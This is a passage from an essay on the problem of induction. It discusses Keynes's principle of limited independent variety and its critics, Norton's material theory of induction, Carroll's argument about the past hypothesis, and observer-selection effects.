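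More evidence of order does not remove the circularity. Suppose two hypotheses both imply that the sun has risen every day until now, but under the first it will keep rising every day for the next million years, and under the second it will not rise tomorrow. Past sunrises do not change the odds between them. A prior that favours short descriptions gives the first hypothesis more weight, because the second has to specify a date, but that prior is itself an assumption about the world.

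Evidence can make a general law more probable without making the next case more predictable. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1928) shows this in *The Principles of Problematic Induction* with counters in a bag. Suppose the bag holds ten counters, each equally likely to be red or white whatever the others are. The chance that all ten are red is 1 in 1,024. Drawing nine red counters raises that chance to 1 in 2, but leaves the chance that the last counter is red at 1 in 2. Likewise, past order makes it more probable that the world's whole history is orderly, if only because part of that history has already been orderly.

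### Explaining success and justifying trust

In 1912, Bertrand Russell distinguished the question of what causes people and animals to expect past patterns to continue from the question of whether they have any reasonable ground for expecting this (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of Induction*). Karl Popper later called these the psychological and the logical problem. The low-entropy explanation concerns a third question, why these expectations have so often turned out right.

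An answer to that third question can use anything we know about the world, including what we learned by induction. An engineer explaining why a bridge has stood for a century can mention the strength of steel, although engineers know about steel only from past tests. The explanation may be wrong, but it is not circular, because it does not try to prove that steel will still be strong tomorrow. Such an explanation also helps people decide which regularities to rely on. Someone who knows that the bridge depends on its steel will trust the bridge less once the steel rusts, however long it has stood.

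Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction without assuming that the world is orderly. His rule is to expect the frequency observed so far to continue. If the frequency of heads in a long series of tosses settles towards some value, the rule will eventually get close to that value, and if it never settles, there is no value to find. Even if a fortune-teller could predict every toss, someone using the rule would notice how often she was right and start to trust her. Reichenbach concluded that induction will work if anything will. However, a rule that ignores the first million tosses and then follows the observed frequency would eventually reach the same value, so his argument gives no reason to trust what induction predicts about tomorrow.

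### Keynes's generators

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes argues that induction has to assume more than strict laws. If the slightest difference in shape or size made bodies obey quite different laws, prediction would be impossible even though nature was lawful. Scientists therefore assume that a part behaves in much the same way in different wholes, an idea close to factorisation.

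Keynes proposed the principle of limited independent variety, which holds that the countless observable properties of things arise from a finite number of "generator properties", some from one generator alone and others from several together. Suppose that two of the generators in a family of minerals are containing copper and having a layered structure. If copper is enough to make a mineral green, and a mineral glows only when it has both copper and layers, then every mineral that glows is green, but green minerals without layers don't glow.

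Three generators can form 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty sets, and each observable property comes from one of them. "Everything with property A has property B" is true if A's set includes all of B's generators. If each property is equally likely to come from any of the seven sets, we can calculate the starting probability of this generalisation by counting.

| Generators behind A | Number of such sets | Sets for B that make "all A are B" true |
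|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 of 7 |
| Two | 3 | 3 of 7 |
| Three | 1 | 7 of 7 |

Of the 49 combinations, 3 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 19 make the generalisation true, so its starting probability is about 39 per cent. Suppose each mineral has each generator independently with probability 1/2. If the generalisation is false, B needs at least one generator that A does not guarantee, so at most half of the minerals with A also have B. Each new mineral with both properties therefore at least doubles the odds that the generalisation is true. After ten such minerals, the odds are more than 640 to 1.

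With 100 generators, the starting probability is only about 3 in 10 trillion, but 52 minerals with both properties are enough to raise the odds above 1,000 to 1. If the starting probability were zero, no number of minerals would help. Keynes therefore thinks induction needs only a starting probability above zero and a real chance that a false generalisation will fail the next test.

### What Keynes's critics found

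According to *The Structure of Physical Individuals*, the philosopher Jean Nicod saw that the number of generators must be below some given limit, not just finite. With 1,000 generators, the starting probability in the example falls to about 1 in 10¹²⁵, and with more generators it can be as small as one likes. Someone who knows only that the number is finite therefore can't set a lower limit above zero on that probability.

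Broad worked out Keynes's theory in detail and raised a similar complaint. He wrote that knowing a probability is greater than zero is of little interest unless we also know that it is greater than some particular number. To calculate the probability, we have to assume how likely a property is to come from each set of generators, and he saw no reasonable principle for choosing these likelihoods. The example treats all seven sets as equally likely, but Broad thought that properties with very few or very many generators would be rare.

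Broad also doubted that observable properties greatly outnumber generators. If there were three generators and only three properties, each property could have its own generator, and no generalisation would be true. If there were a fourth property, anything with the first three would also have the fourth, because it would already have every generator. But Broad thought that we observe only a few kinds of property, such as colour and temperature, and that nature looks varied because each kind has many possible values. Keynes's principle could then support a crude law, such as that everything with one kind of property also has another kind, but not a law that relates their values.

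Another problem is that one property can have several causes. If chromium as well as copper can make a mineral green, a green mineral may lack the other properties that copper produces. Keynes accepted that induction might support only conclusions such as "any given A is probably B", not "all A are B". He observed that people are more convinced that the sun will rise tomorrow than that it will always rise.

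The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright objected to Keynes's condition that a false generalisation must have a real chance of failing when tested. As Broad (1944) reports in a review, a single exception makes a generalisation false. If one mineral in a billion is an exception, a million minerals in a row will very probably fit the generalisation, so they are hardly evidence that there are no exceptions. In an extreme case, the sun stops rising tomorrow, and the generalisation that it rises every day passes every test before then.

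Keynes thought experience could support his principle of limited variety without circularity. Suppose someone initially gives limited variety a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the regularities we have observed would be certain with limited variety and would have a one in a million chance without it, observing them raises the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Broad agreed that experience could help. He mentioned that people use similar materials to build watches, cars and gramophones that behave very differently, which makes it somewhat plausible that nature's variety arises in the same way. But he thought nothing comparable supports generalisations about minds.

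This reasoning supports limited variety as a description of what we have observed. To extend it to the future, Keynes argued that position in time makes no difference by itself, and that we know this directly from understanding what time is. Broad replied that things at different times also have different surroundings, so they never differ in position alone. He compared nature to a bag so large that we can't reach most of the counters, which means we can't assume that the ones we draw are a fair sample. Keynes admitted that saying "the assumption is after all a very little one" does not answer the sceptic.

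Keynes's theory therefore shows how little a learner has to assume, but it does not show that the assumption is true. The philosopher Peden argues that later thinkers usually departed from Keynes because of the problem of choosing starting probabilities, and that their theories do not obviously solve that problem any better.

### Local facts instead of one uniformity

Norton thinks the search for a general assumption is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that particular facts about a subject justify each inductive inference in it. Marie Curie examined a few specks of radium chloride and concluded that all its crystals belong to the same geometrical family. Earlier research supported this inference because it had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. The same research gave her no reason to think that all samples would be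 the same size. An inference about size would have the same form, from all observed samples to all samples, so the form can't be what makes one inference good and the other bad.

Norton also asks how to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. It could be the odd numbers, or the odd primes with 1 included, or the decimal digits of 359/2,645, which continue 2, 7, 7. The numbers alone give no reason to prefer any of these. For Galileo, however, they were the relative distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, and he believed that the ratios were the same whatever interval he used. If the interval doubles, the odd numbers combine into 4, 12 and 20, which have the same ratio of 1 to 3 to 5. The primes fail this test because they combine into 4, 12 and 24, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 6. Norton reports that only one family of laws passes the test for every interval, and that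 the first two distances then single out the odd numbers.

Norton sees no single fact that could justify all inductive inferences. The best-known candidate is John Stuart Mill's principle that nature is uniform. Norton quotes Wesley Salmon's verdict that every version of it is "either too strong to be true or else too weak to be useful". Taken literally, the principle is false, because most features of the world vary from place to place. A more generous reading claims only that some features are uniform, without identifying them.

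The claim that we live in a low-entropy universe faces the same objection if it is meant to justify predictions. A chemist can't use it to decide whether to generalise about a crystal's shape or its size. Norton also considers combining all the local facts into one enormous fact. He objects that nobody could state this fact more briefly than by listing its parts, and that a chemist would still have to pick out the part about crystals.

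The best defence of the low-entropy claim is that it explains why there are so many useful local facts. Crystals of one substance usually have the same form because their atoms are alike and attract each other in the same way everywhere. The locality and symmetry that Lin and colleagues found in physics help to explain regularities in many other fields. In principle, a few laws and an initial state might imply most of Norton's enormous fact, so it could be stated much more briefly than as a list. But nobody could carry out the calculation, so chemists still need to know about crystals. Norton is therefore right about what justifies particular predictions, but local facts can still have a common explanation. Goldblum and colleagues' image networks also predicted flight delays, which is some evidence for a common explanation because their success would be a surprising coincidence if photographs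 and flights had nothing in common.

Norton also claims that his theory dissolves Hume's problem. In his view, the problem arises only if induction follows universal rules, which would themselves need justification. Critics reply that each local fact needs evidence that depends on further facts, so the justification either never ends or goes in a circle. Norton answers that the facts of a mature science support each other in many directions. He argues that a circle of support is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined, and that scientists can fix either fault through ordinary research.

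This describes well how scientists support their claims, but Hume's question still applies to the whole network of facts. The facts about crystals might hold forever or only until tonight. All present evidence fits both possibilities, so no research done today can settle which is true.

### Could our memories be accidents?

Hume assumed that we know what happened in the past. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by counting arrangements of particles, gives us reason to doubt that too. Suppose a box holds 100 molecules and 25 of them are now in the left half. The laws of motion work the same way forward and backward in time. If every arrangement with 25 on the left is equally likely, the molecules will probably be split almost evenly an hour from now, and by the same reasoning they probably were an hour ago. The chance that they were all in the right half an hour ago is only about 1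 in 10³⁰. Unless we know something else about how the box started, the present imbalance is most likely a chance fluctuation.

Sean Carroll applies this reasoning to memory in his blog post *What we know, and don't, and why*. In his example, someone remembers getting a sweater last Christmas, knows the laws of physics, and assumes that every microstate compatible with the present large-scale state of the world is equally likely. Most of those microstates come from a more disordered past, in which case the memory arose by chance. Very few come from the more orderly past in which the person got the sweater. The assumption therefore implies that the memory is almost certainly false, and the same argument applies to photographs, fossils and laboratory notebooks.

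Carroll, drawing on David Albert, responds that nobody can consistently accept this conclusion. The argument relies on laws of physics that people believe because of experiments they remember or read about. If those records are accidents, they are not evidence for the laws, and the argument loses its support. Carroll calls such a set of beliefs "cognitively unstable". He concludes that we should give up the assumption that all possible pasts are equally likely and adopt the past hypothesis, that the universe began with very low entropy. The memory of the sweater is then probably accurate.

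The response shows only that physics gives nobody a good reason to believe that their memories are all accidents. It does not prove that our memories are accurate, because a person whose memories were all accidents could make the same argument. Adopting the past hypothesis makes our beliefs fit together, since reliable records support the physics and the physics explains why records are reliable. But we have no independent check on the two together, because the evidence for a low-entropy beginning comes from the same records.

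The past hypothesis also does not answer Hume's question. It makes records of the past trustworthy, but it is compatible with laws that stop holding tomorrow.

### Learners exist only in learnable worlds

Another answer is that we were bound to find an orderly world, because only an orderly world could contain observers. Carroll notes that regions at thermal equilibrium contain no living beings, and life would be even less likely in a patternless world. Because of this observer-selection effect, anyone who asks why prediction works will live in an orderly world, even if nearly all worlds are disordered.

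Observer selection could explain why we find order in our past, but it gives no reason to expect that order to continue. Suppose a fair coin toss determines what happens in a world on each of eleven days, and observers can exist on the tenth day only if the first ten tosses all land heads. Of the 2,048 possible histories, two begin with ten heads. The eleventh toss lands heads in one and tails in the other, so observers who have seen ten heads have no more reason to expect heads than tails.

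Observers who could exist only if a daily coin toss landed heads ten times in a row might suspect that a law makes every toss land heads. Ten heads would be certain under that law but have only a 1 in 1,024 chance with a fair coin. If the observers count their own existence as evidence, the odds of the law rise by a factor of 1,024. If they take their existence as given, they would have seen ten heads either way, so the odds do not change. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is correct. Neither helps to distinguish a law that holds forever from one that holds for exactly ten days.

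Observer selection also explains only as much order as observers need. Astronomers find that hydrogen in distant galaxies absorbs the same pattern of colours as hydrogen on Earth, after correcting for the galaxies' motion and distance. Life on Earth does not seem to depend on this match. If selection from disorder were the whole explanation, such regularities should be rare outside our surroundings. Finding them is evidence that the same laws hold throughout the observable universe, including places that no observer needs. But this evidence comes from light that has already arrived, so expecting the next measurement to agree requires a further induction.
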